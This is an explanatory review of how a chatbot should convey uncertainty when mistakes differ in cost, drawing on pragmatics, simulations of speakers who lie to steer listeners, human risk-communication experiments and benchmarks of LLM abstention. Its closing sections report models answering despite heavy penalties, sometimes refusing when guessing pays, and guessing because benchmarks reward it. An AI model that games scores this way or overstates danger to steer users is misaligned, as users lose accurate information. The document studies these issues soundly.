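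This trade-off doesn't include the harm a wrong guess might do. "Edible" is an excellent guess about the forager's mushroom, since the only safer answer is "edible or deadly", which rules out nothing. A forager who recognises it as a guess should leave the mushroom alone, because a guess can be good even when it has only a 38% chance of being right. The defence therefore works for "My guess is a field mushroom" but not for "It's a field mushroom", which is phrased as an assertion. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) applies this norm to speakers who are unsure. By that norm, a chatbot that is 95% sure shouldn't flatly assert "edible" to anyone, even the album keeper, whom the answer would serve well.

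Even a clearly marked guess leaves out the other possibilities. A beginner who hears "I'd guess a field mushroom" may not realize that the mushroom could instead be a poisonous species.

The last defence is that the chatbot can state its confidence. "It's 95% likely to be edible" no longer suggests certainty, and a forager who has worked out a threshold of 99.9% can decide correctly. But many people haven't worked one out. If the chatbot can expect the forager to hear "95%" as "go ahead", Benz and van Rooij's reasoning applies again, because a cooperative adviser would add a warning, and leaving it out implies that 95% is high enough to eat the mushroom.

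Vaguer expressions of confidence help less. Égré and colleagues consider a guest who knows that a party had between 40 and 100 people, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it had between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is certain to be true but not very informative, while "between 60 and 80" may be false. They argue that "around 70" is often the best choice, because it conveys that numbers near 70 are more likely without ruling out 85. "Probably a field mushroom" similarly favours one species without excluding others. But it is consistent with either a 20% or a 0.01% chance that the mushroom is deadly, and the forager should eat it only if the chance is 0.01%.

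### Speaking to inform and speaking to steer

If a bare best guess can lead someone to a bad act, a chatbot might instead say whatever leads to a good one. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a simple mathematical model. The model builds on the rational speech act framework, which turns Grice's ideas into equations for speakers who predict how listeners will take their words (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*).

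Sumers and colleagues imagine a friend about to step into a busy street. A speaker might shout "Cross after that car passes!", which tells the friend what to do, or "Look both ways!", which helps the friend decide both now and at the next street. The researchers compare three kinds of speaker that score possible messages differently.

| Speaker | Score of message u | A message scores well if the listener |
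|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | log P(w \| u) | comes to believe the truth |
| Action-oriented | log π(a* \| u) | takes the one best action |
| Combined | Σ π(a \| u) R(a, w) | does well on average |

Here w is the true state of the world, and P(w | u) is the probability the listener assigns to w after hearing message u. The listener takes action a with probability π(a | u) and receives reward R(a, w), and a* is the action with the highest reward. The combined speaker's score is the sum of the rewards of all the available actions, each weighted by how likely the listener is to take it. A speaker sends higher-scoring messages more often, but doesn't always send the highest-scoring one.

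The listener in their game chooses one of three objects. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. For example, green is worth 2, blue −2 and a circle 1. The speaker knows all these values but can send only one message about one feature, and the listener believes it. If the best object is a circle, the speaker may do well to say, falsely, that circles are worth 2, because this makes the listener more likely to pick it.

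In Simulation 1, one object had a high value and the other two had none. With these values, all three speakers behaved identically and told only the truth. In Simulation 2, every object had its own value, and the speakers tailored their messages to the three objects in front of the listener. Sumers and colleagues averaged the results over all 84 possible sets of three.

| Speaker | Truthful messages | Listener picks the best object | Reward in the immediate choice | Average reward across all choices |
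|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-oriented | 100% | 49.9% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action-oriented | 33% | 77.2% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 36% | 74.2% | 1.28 | 0.522 |

The action-oriented speaker lied two-thirds of the time and more than doubled the listener's reward in the immediate choice. But across all choices, listeners who kept the false beliefs did about 10% worse than those who had heard random truths. Listeners picked the best object less often with the combined speaker than with the action-oriented one, but they earned more. In one set, for example, the action-oriented speaker pushed them towards the red circle, while the combined speaker did better by steering them away from the blue square. An adviser on mushrooms has the same reason to care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about getting the best one.

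In Simulation 3, the speakers chose their messages with all nine objects in view, and the listeners again faced sets of three. The action-oriented speaker now told the truth 44% of the time and the combined speaker 53%, and their average rewards rose to 0.748 and 0.949 respectively. The action-oriented speaker did worse than the combined speaker because it kept promoting the best object, the green circle, which was often not in the listener's set.

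The finding that lies harm later choices isn't fully robust. Sumers and colleagues also ran a version in which speakers always sent a message with the highest score. The action-oriented speaker of Simulation 2 still lied more than half the time, yet its listeners averaged 0.690 across all choices, compared with 0.539 for the truthful speaker's listeners. The truthful speaker is easy to beat because it picks true messages at random, even if they are useless for the choice at hand. In the same version of Simulation 3, the combined speaker always sent the same true and useful message, that green is worth 2. Its listeners averaged 1.28, the best result across all choices for any speaker in the study.

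### Exaggerating the danger

A chatbot that calls the forager's mushroom "deadly", when it thinks the mushroom is 95% likely to be edible, acts like the action-oriented speaker. The forager leaves the mushroom and gets 0, instead of the expected payoff of −49.05 from eating it after being told only "edible". But the forager would also get 0 by heeding an honest warning. The speakers in the game had a reason to distort because they could mention only one feature. A chatbot can name the likely species, mention the death cap and advise against eating in two sentences.

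The exaggeration also fails if the forager has an option that the chatbot overlooked. Visiting the infallible expert from the first section is worth 0.85 when a mushroom is 95% likely to be edible, but 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 when it is 95% likely to be deadly. A forager who believes "deadly" will throw the mushroom away and miss the 0.85. The gardener will dig up a mushroom that should be left in the lawn.

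A defender of exaggeration could reply that some people ignore honest warnings. Suppose 10% of foragers would eat the mushroom after an honest warning, but only 1% after hearing that it is deadly. The lie then saves 9% of them from a loss of 49.05 units, an average of about 4.4 per forager, which is far more than the loss from a missed visit to the expert. With stakes this high, the effect on trust could be a stronger argument against lying than a few wasted mushrooms. If foragers later learn from a field guide that the warning was exaggerated, and another 9% of them therefore ignore the next warning about an equally risky mushroom, the whole gain is lost. The simulations can't show how likely this is, because their listeners believe every message. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for experiments with people.

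The objection from honesty doesn't depend on such calculations. Grice's maxim of Quality forbids saying what one believes to be false, and he later came to think it was not just one rule among several. In a passage that the linguist Gunlogson quotes, he wrote that false information isn't a poor kind of information; "it is just not information". On that view, a chatbot that says "deadly" to get a safe result is no longer answering the forager's question, even badly.

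Another objection concerns autonomy, the user's right to make their own decision. The action-oriented speaker decides what the listener should do and then finds words that will bring it about. Sumers and colleagues describe the combined speaker as treating the listener as an independent agent, who makes the choice. Yet in Simulation 2 the combined speaker lied almost as often as the action-oriented one, and letting the listener choose doesn't do much for autonomy if the choice is based on false information. A user who hears a false fact doesn't know that there is anything to question, while a user who hears "Don't eat it" knows that this is a recommendation and can ask for the reasons or ignore it. The objection is weaker when a warning is blunt but true, because the warning serves almost every forager's wish to avoid being poisoned.

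Respect for the user's choice can also go too far. Teaching a forager how to tell a field mushroom from a death cap is like saying "Look both ways!" It leaves them the most freedom, because they can judge this find and later ones for themselves. But a beginner who would still miss one death cap in fifty is better off never eating such mushrooms.

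## Experiments on how people give and take advice under uncertainty

Grice and his successors assume that speakers think about what a listener needs before they answer. Psychologists have tested this by asking strangers for the time. Someone whose watch reads 3:08 will often answer "It's ten past three", which is false but easier to take in, and accurate enough for most purposes. *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002) reports three experiments in France on why people round and whether they stop when the exact minute matters.

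### Strangers asked the time

The experimenters didn't look at the watches, so they used the answers to estimate how often people rounded. If nobody rounded, about 20% of the answers would fall on a multiple of five minutes, so the experimenters treated any excess as rounding.

| Who answered | People | Estimated share who rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Students with analogue watches | 49 | 97% |
| Students with digital watches | 38 | 57% |
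| Shoppers who heard only the question | 44 | 94% |
| Shoppers who heard that the asker's watch was wrong | 42 | 49% |
| Park visitors, 16 to 30 minutes before the asker's appointment | 40 | 97% |
| Park visitors, 14 minutes or less before it | 59 | 75% |

More than half of the students with digital watches rounded the time, although reading it out would have been easier, so laziness can't be the whole explanation for rounding. The shoppers and park visitors all had analogue watches. In the park, the experimenters always asked the same question and mentioned an appointment on the hour or half hour. People gave the exact minute more often when the appointment was close, although nobody had asked them to be precise.

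Many of these strangers worked out within seconds what the listener would do with the answer. But about half the shoppers still rounded after hearing why the minute mattered. Some may have doubted that their watch was right to the minute, in which case "ten past" was all they knew. *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*, which reports four more experiments on answers about the time, mentions "It is almost 3" as another possible reply. The listener can tell that this time is rounded, and in which direction.

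### When truth and usefulness conflict

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, designed a game in which the most useful message was sometimes plainly untrue, rather than slightly inaccurate like a time that is two minutes out. The game worked much like the simulated one in the previous section, but real people sent the messages, and the objects were mushrooms whose colours and textures had values. The rules appear in Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a computer version of the study's model.

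The researchers estimated how much weight people gave to usefulness, on a scale from 0 (caring only about truth) to 1 (caring only about usefulness). They also encouraged some groups to favour one aim or the other. Participants chose from thirty messages in one experiment and decided whether to endorse particular messages in the other.

| Group | Weight on usefulness when choosing | Weight on usefulness when endorsing |
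|---|---|---|
| Nudged towards truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Not nudged | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Nudged towards usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

People in the middle row traded truth off against usefulness, and even those whom the researchers had nudged towards usefulness gave truth some weight. Van der Henst and colleagues argue that helpful speakers aim at truth only as far as usefulness requires it, but in that case these people should have given usefulness a weight of 1.

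This is some evidence that people want honesty as well as good results from an adviser, though the game tested only speakers, not the people they advised. The stakes were also small, with mushrooms worth from −3 to 3, so the weights may not apply to someone who could prevent a death by exaggerating.

### What "possibly" means when the outcome is bad

Listeners also take the stakes into account, sometimes when interpreting the speaker's words. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that the same phrase conveys different probabilities depending on how common and how severe the event is. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe one of Weber and Hilton's experiments, in which a doctor used the same words, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. People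 estimated the probability the doctor had in mind, and gave higher estimates for more severe conditions.

In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked 810 people to imagine their family doctor saying they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-matching probability averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

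Bonnefon and Villejoubert suspected that people took "possibly" as a polite way to break bad news. They asked participants whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or out of tact. For insomnia, 17% chose tact, compared with 60% for deafness. Those who chose tact put the probability of deafness at 74% on average, while the others put it at 55%. The difference between insomnia and deafness disappeared among the 295 people who thought the doctor was uncertain about both, who gave averages of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

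A rival explanation is that people prefer the less harmful mistake. Underestimating the risk of deafness could be worse than overestimating it, so a cautious listener gives a higher number. The answers from the 295 people are evidence against this, because they also thought deafness was the worse news but showed no bias. However, the question about tact came last, so some people may have chosen "tact" to justify a high number they had already given. An experiment that randomly assigned which reason people were told for the doctor saying "possibly" would be a better test.

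The two explanations make different predictions about how people interpret warnings about mushrooms. "It's possibly deadly" isn't embarrassing or hurtful news about the listener, so people have little reason to hear it as tact. If politeness causes the bias, they should interpret "possibly" in much the same way whether the mushroom is deadly or merely tastes bad, but if unequal losses cause it, they should take "possibly deadly" to mean a higher probability.

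The forager should leave any mushroom with more than a 0.1% chance of being deadly, so whether "possibly" means 55% or 74% makes no difference to them. The word's meaning matters more to the gardener, who should dig a mushroom up only if that chance is above 10%. If the chatbot says "possibly deadly" and means 5%, the gardener will probably dig up a mushroom that should stay. Listeners count the same loss twice if they read a higher probability into the word because death is so bad, and then weigh how bad death would be when deciding what to do.

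A number leaves less room for interpretation than "possibly", but people may not remember it accurately. Patt and Schrag describe an experiment in which people considered the risk of catching malaria on a trip to either Calcutta or Honolulu. When they later tried to recall the probability, those who had considered the Calcutta trip remembered a higher one.

Severity can also affect the person giving the warning. Almost all earlier research on politeness and probability had studied listeners, according to *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* tested professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia on scenarios with either minor or severe impacts. Severity influenced which likelihood category they chose, so users can't assume that an expert's "likely" describes only the probability.

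### A forecast, a probability or advice

Weather researchers have compared several forms of reply that a chatbot could use. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked 304 people, recruited from psychology courses, to manage a town's roads for 120 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget. Leaving the roads unsalted cost nothing if the temperature stayed above freezing and $6,000 if it didn't, so the action threshold for salting was a 16.7% chance of frost (1,000/6,000). Participants saw the actual temperature after each decision and could win a few real dollars.

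Everyone received a single forecast, such as 35°F, three degrees above freezing. Some also received a probability ("20% chance"), the same figure as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice from a computer that applied the right threshold ("Salting is recommended"). These are the results for the 150 people who began with the more accurate of two sets of forecasts.

| Forecast | Average loss per night compared with the best choices | Salted when the chance of frost was 10–16% | Didn't salt when it was 17–23% |
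|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| With a probability | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| With a frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |

Participants who received a probability or a frequency did significantly better than those who received only a temperature. Advice made no significant difference, even though following it every night would have produced the best possible decisions. LeClerc suggests that people distrusted advice based on someone else's tolerance for risk. Many of the advice's warnings also turned out to be unnecessary, and participants followed it for an average of only three nights before giving up.

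However, when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, people who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, more often than those who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance apparently seemed too small to justify paying for salt, although it was above the threshold. Of the 155 people who saw a probability or a frequency, only 2 said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty. Those who said they used a fixed percentage as their cut-off gave an average of about 31%, nearly twice the right figure.

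This is a serious problem for the suggestion that a chatbot should give a calibrated probability and let users apply their own thresholds. These participants knew how much each mistake would cost and had dozens of nights to learn, yet very few worked out when to act. A forager who hears "5% chance that it's deadly" has no such cost figures and could die from the first mistake.

The participants would also have done better on average with a much cruder rule, salting every night, which is what the minimax principle recommends. On the nights with more accurate forecasts, this would have cost $1,000, less than the average for every group. People given a probability averaged about $1,015, and those given only a temperature averaged about $1,064. The best possible decisions would have cost an average of $924. When one mistake is much worse than the other, always taking the precaution can be better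 than relying on a judgment that people make badly.

The benefit of probabilities also depended on the order of the forecasts. Among people who began with the less accurate set, the form of the forecast made no significant difference, and the poor start lowered their trust and made their later decisions worse. A chatbot whose first answers are inaccurate may have trouble regaining users' trust by giving good probabilities.

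LeClerc then tried to make the advice more persuasive by explaining it. In an experiment with 169 people, some read the calculation behind the threshold and others read why following the advice would lead to better results in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved average results. The advice helped a little near the threshold, where people given unexplained advice made the wrong choice 35% of the time, compared with 41% for people given no advice.

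Another experiment, with 178 people, combined advice with a probability or a frequency. Advice with a probability reduced the average cost per night to $1,034, and advice with a frequency reduced it to $1,054, from $1,121 for people who saw only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that the two kinds of information work best together, but this experiment does not fully support that. It had no group with a probability alone, so the probability could have been responsible for the whole improvement.

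Probabilities also had mixed effects on how people responded to tornado warnings. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* (2024) compared an ordinary warning area on a map with versions that also gave probabilities. When the area's edge marked a 10% chance of a tornado, people shown probabilities made better decisions about sheltering where the chance was high and worse ones where it was low. Overall, they did no better than people shown the ordinary warning. When the edge marked a chance of about 30%, they did better overall.

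### False alarms

Most warnings about small risks turn out to be false alarms. To test whether this makes people ignore good advice, LeClerc ran the salting game again with 388 people and a penalty of $5,000, which made 20% the correct threshold for salting. The computer recommended salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. With the 10% threshold, it recommended salting on 56 of 60 nights, and 68% of those recommendations were false alarms, compared with 64% at the correct threshold.

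People trusted the more cautious computer less and were less likely to follow its advice. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers considered this a moderate "cry wolf" effect. People who used the more cautious computer also made worse decisions, but this may be partly because its advice was worse, since salting at a 10% chance of frost wastes money.

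Raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30% to reduce false alarms brought no significant improvement in trust, compliance or results. At 40%, trust was slightly higher, but people's choices matched the advice no more closely than if they had never seen it. Adding a probability to the advice worked better. At the correct threshold, it made people more likely to follow the advice and cut the average cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, though this was only slightly better than if they had salted every night.

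A chatbot that gives foragers good advice will produce far more false alarms than this. If it warns against eating mushrooms that are each 5% likely to be deadly, 95% of its warnings will concern edible ones. The effect on trust may still be smaller than in the salting game, because players saw the temperature after every decision, while a forager who throws a mushroom away usually never learns whether it was safe. Someone who keeps eating the mushrooms despite the warnings will find that most are safe, and may decide that the chatbot is too cautious.

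### Hedged answers from AI

Experiments with AI answers have mostly tested whether hedges stop people from trusting wrong ones. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

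Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared how confident language models were in their answers with how confident people were after reading the models' explanations. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when they didn't make the answers more accurate. The gap narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. A long and fluent description of a field mushroom may therefore reassure a forager more than it should, even if everything in it is true.

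Neither study shows whether hedges lead people to better actions when some mistakes are worse than others. Counting correct answers means weighting every mistake equally, which suits the album keeper but not the forager. If a warning persuaded foragers to treat every mushroom as deadly when each was 95% likely to be edible, none of them would be poisoned. But they would be right only 5% of the time, so the warning would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

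*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varies how finely a model's answer expresses uncertainty. It uses measures adapted from Kim and colleagues' experiment, including whether people accept the answer and whether their final answer is correct. It also records whether they open the model's links or search the internet themselves, which is more useful for the forager's case. Checking can be the best response to a hedge, as it is for a forager who can show the mushroom to a reliable expert.

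### A warning attached to a confident identification

A chatbot could also identify the mushroom confidently and add a warning: "It's a field mushroom. Don't eat it unless an expert has checked it." None of these experiments tests whether such a warning changes what people do. The closest comparison is the forecast of 35°F followed by "Salting is recommended", which combines a reassuring best guess with advice to prepare in case it is wrong. In LeClerc's first experiment, that advice did not work significantly better than the temperature alone. In the false-alarm experiment, similar advice worked better when people could also see the chance of frost.

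This suggests the chatbot should say why it is giving the warning, for example "There's about a 5% chance it's a death cap, which could kill you." But losing virtual money on a cold night is very different from dying, and people may obey a warning about poison even if they would ignore a similar one about road salt. Or they may take the poison warning for a standard disclaimer.

In a direct test, researchers would show people the same mushroom photograph with one of three replies: the identification alone, the identification with a warning, or both plus the probability of a deadly mistake. They would then ask people whether they would eat the mushroom, leave it or take it to an expert. If 10% of people would eat it after one reply and 5% after another, researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a mushroom with a 5% chance of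 being deadly, that difference would be worth an average of about 2.5 good meals per person who asked.

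## Tests of whether models respond to the cost of an error

Ideally, a chatbot would give a warning when a mistake could have serious consequences and leave it out otherwise. The companies that build chatbots publish documents about how their models should handle this, and researchers have tested whether models become more careful as the consequences of a mistake become more serious.

### What developers ask for

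OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes these values. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, which is a reason to tell the forager that the mushroom has a 5% chance of being deadly. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, which is a reason to advise against eating the mushroom.

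The Spec also limits how far a model should steer people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that lets the model raise consequences the user has overlooked but warns it against "substituting its own judgment" for the user's. A model that followed this passage would explain its warning to the forager and let them choose. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. The forager's case is also fairly obvious once someone has noticed the risk, but the gardener's is harder because it depends on how badly the dog might be harmed.

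Earlier versions discussed uncertainty in more detail. OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. The Spec's 2025 wording also gave a rule of thumb: mention uncertainty when it would, or should, influence what the user does. This is close to the idea that an adviser must mention any danger big enough to change the best action. The same wording ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

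1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

A model can't use this ranking to decide when to answer, because it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. The same ranking fits both the album keeper, who needs the model to be only 50% sure, and the forager, who needs it to be 99.9% sure.

Developers also want their models to stop hedging needlessly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a March 2026 update to one of ChatGPT's models reduced unnecessary caveats, and that an August 2026 update to the Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A caveat about death caps is vital for the forager but unnecessary for the album keeper, so a developer who removes caveats has to make sure the model can tell these users apart.

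Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution for its model, Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and to share relevant information by default. Anthropic also treats too much caution as a real failing, such as refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms or adding unnecessary caveats. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character.

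Both companies therefore want a model to be more careful when more is at stake, but neither document quantifies how careful. That is reasonable, since the right number depends on the user, but it means that nobody can tell from the documents how a model will behave. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well they follow it. To find out whether a model responds to the consequences of a mistake, a tester has to change those consequences and keep everything else the same.

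### Points for right, wrong and refused answers

Exam questions make this easy to test, because the tester can change the points for a wrong answer. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave four-option multiple-choice questions to six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller version each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The prompt told the model to score as high as possible and stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, which always scored 0.

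In the harshest of the main settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. By the threshold formula from the first section, a model should answer only when it is more than 8/9 (about 89%) sure of being right. In the most lenient setting, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, which lowers the threshold to 1/9 (about 11%). Even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 points. To maximize its score in this setting, a model should never refuse.

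The models changed their behaviour a little. When the prompt stated the points for right and wrong answers, average scores in the harsh settings were slightly better than when it didn't. But the models still answered far too often when mistakes carried a large penalty, and refused some questions when guessing would have raised their score on average.

The problem is clearest in two extreme settings. In the first, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models had no reason to answer. Yet on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they refused only 6% to 42% of the time. In the second, a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, but the models still refused some questions.

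The models did better when they only had to decide whether to bet. Wu and colleagues replaced the exam questions with a gamble in which one of four boxes was right and the model had no information about which. With nothing to gain and a point to lose, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could work out whether a bet was worth taking, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a science question and judging how likely their answer was to be right.

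### Splitting the task into steps

Wu and colleagues therefore tried giving the model one job at a time:

1. One prompt asks the question and doesn't mention points.
2. Another shows the model its answer and asks how likely it is to be right.
3. A last prompt gives the model that confidence and the points, and asks whether to answer or refuse.

They compared this *prompt chaining* with a single prompt that listed the same steps. The table gives average scores for the six models on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, and on GPQA. A score of 1 means every answer was right, and a model that refused every question would score 0.

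| Method | MedQA, +1/−8 | MedQA, +8/−1 | GPQA, +1/−8 | GPQA, +8/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points not mentioned | −0.62 | 0.80 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Points stated | −0.57 | 0.79 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Steps listed in one prompt | −0.60 | 0.80 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.76 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

When wrong answers carried a high penalty, giving the steps in separate prompts helped a great deal, while listing them in one prompt made little difference. With separate prompts, the models were much more likely to calculate the expected value of answering. Without that calculation, they could also be too cautious. In one sample output, a model that was 95% sure of its answer refused because a wrong answer would lose 8 points, even though the expected value of answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55.

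GPT-4o scored higher on the medical questions when it refused selectively. Its score when the prompt didn't mention points implies that it was right about 91% of the time, just above the 89% threshold, so it scored only 0.15 by answering everything. With separate prompts, it withheld some of its weaker answers and scored 0.48.

On the science questions, the average score improved from −3.47 to −1.31, but the models would have done better still by refusing every question. With separate prompts, GPT-4o scored better when a wrong answer lost 8 points (−0.05) than when it lost 4 (−1.12), probably because its stated confidence was usually between 80% and 89%. That is high enough to answer under the 4-point penalty, where the threshold is 80%, but not under the 8-point penalty, where it is 89%. GPT-4o was right on only about 52% of these questions, so it should rarely have answered under either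 penalty.

Better confidence estimates did lead to better decisions. When the second prompt showed the model only the letter of its answer, its confidence was better calibrated than when it also saw its own reasoning. The better-calibrated version scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect of explanations on people, who became more confident after reading longer ones even if the answers were no more accurate.

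Using separate prompts lowered scores slightly when guessing was the better strategy, because the models still refused some questions. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse in that case. A forced choice is the right design when even a random answer is better than none, though it would be dangerous for the forager.

The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the same weakness. On GPQA with an 8-point penalty, o3-mini scored −1.69 without the points stated, −1.74 with them stated, and −0.52 with separate prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68, −1.41 and −0.23 under the same three conditions.

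### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used newer models and a wider range of penalties. In their test, RiskEval, a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The threshold for answering is therefore about 9% at the lowest penalty and 99% at the highest. They told the model the points but not the threshold, and asked it how confident it was.

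The ten models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, questions from GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), and extremely difficult expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer made almost no difference to how often the models answered. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct, because a larger penalty doesn't make a mistake more likely. The models went wrong in deciding whether to answer. With penalties of 10 or more on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-mini's decision to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 16% of the time. That confidence averaged 86%, well below the 91% to 99% needed to justify answering at those penalties.

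The prompt's wording may partly explain this result. It included the instruction "provide your best answer", which sounds like a request to answer rather than abstain. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that instructed models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low. This changed very little, but the prompt still asked for a best answer. A version without that request would be a fairer test.

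The newest model in either study, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025, so the results also don't establish how models released later in 2026 behave.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model states a useful confidence but doesn't act on it, a program can use that confidence to decide whether to give the model's answer. Wang and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with the threshold for the penalty, which the model never saw, and counted the question as answered only if the confidence was high enough.

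They measured the results with *normalized utility*, which is the average score divided by (1 + penalty). This keeps scores comparable when penalties differ greatly. For a model that answers everything, normalized utility is its accuracy minus the threshold. If such a model is right 30% of the time and the penalty is 100, its normalized utility is 0.30 − 0.99 = −0.69. A model that abstains from everything gets 0.

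Here are some results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Model decides | Outside threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The outside threshold prevented most of GPT-5-mini's losses and improved all ten models' results on this exam. But all ten still finished below 0, so abstaining every time would have been better. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0 because its stated confidence was so low that the threshold rejected nearly all its answers.

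On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. Models with gaps that large don't have a reliable estimate to act on, so it is hard to accept the suggestion of Wang and colleagues that models "know" when they might be wrong and merely fail to act on it. The suggestion fits the easier GPQA Diamond much better. GPT-5-mini's gap there was about 9 points, and the outside threshold raised its normalized utility at high penalties from −0.181 to +0.007. That is only slightly better than abstaining, but even a perfect model could score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100.

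Confidence can also be too low. GPT-5-nano answered roughly 97% of the school mathematics problems correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 81%. When the program applied the threshold, the model's average result across all penalties fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425, because the program discarded correct answers.

An outside threshold therefore requires confidence that is roughly calibrated near the threshold and a penalty that someone has to set. Wang and colleagues set the penalty themselves. The developer of an app for foragers could choose a reasonable figure, since almost everyone who uses the app is considering eating what they find. A general chatbot also serves gardeners and people who keep photo albums, so no single penalty would suit all its users.

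The penalty often doesn't need to be exact, as the forager's case showed. A very high penalty causes a different problem. If it sets the confidence threshold at 99.9%, a model whose stated confidence never exceeds 99% would never meet it, and the app would reject every mushroom regardless of the model's answer.

### Training with confidence targets

Training can change a model's habit of guessing, whereas prompts and outside programs work around it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this habit to the way developers score models. Most of the influential tests they reviewed give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it, so a model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers who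 compete on such tests therefore favour models that guess.

Their remedy is to state a *confidence target*, t, in each test's instructions. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then above 0 exactly when the probability of a right answer is above t.

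| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

The gardener's threshold matches the 90% row, and the forager's matches the last row. A tester can give a model the same questions with several targets and see whether it abstains more often as the target rises.

Kalai and colleagues want these targets in the well-known tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence if the main rankings still rewarded guessing. RiskEval uses the same kind of scoring but leaves the model to work out the target. Its results suggest that stating a scoring rule in a prompt has little effect on a model whose training never rewarded following it. The proposal by Kalai and colleagues would therefore influence models through what developers choose to train and release.

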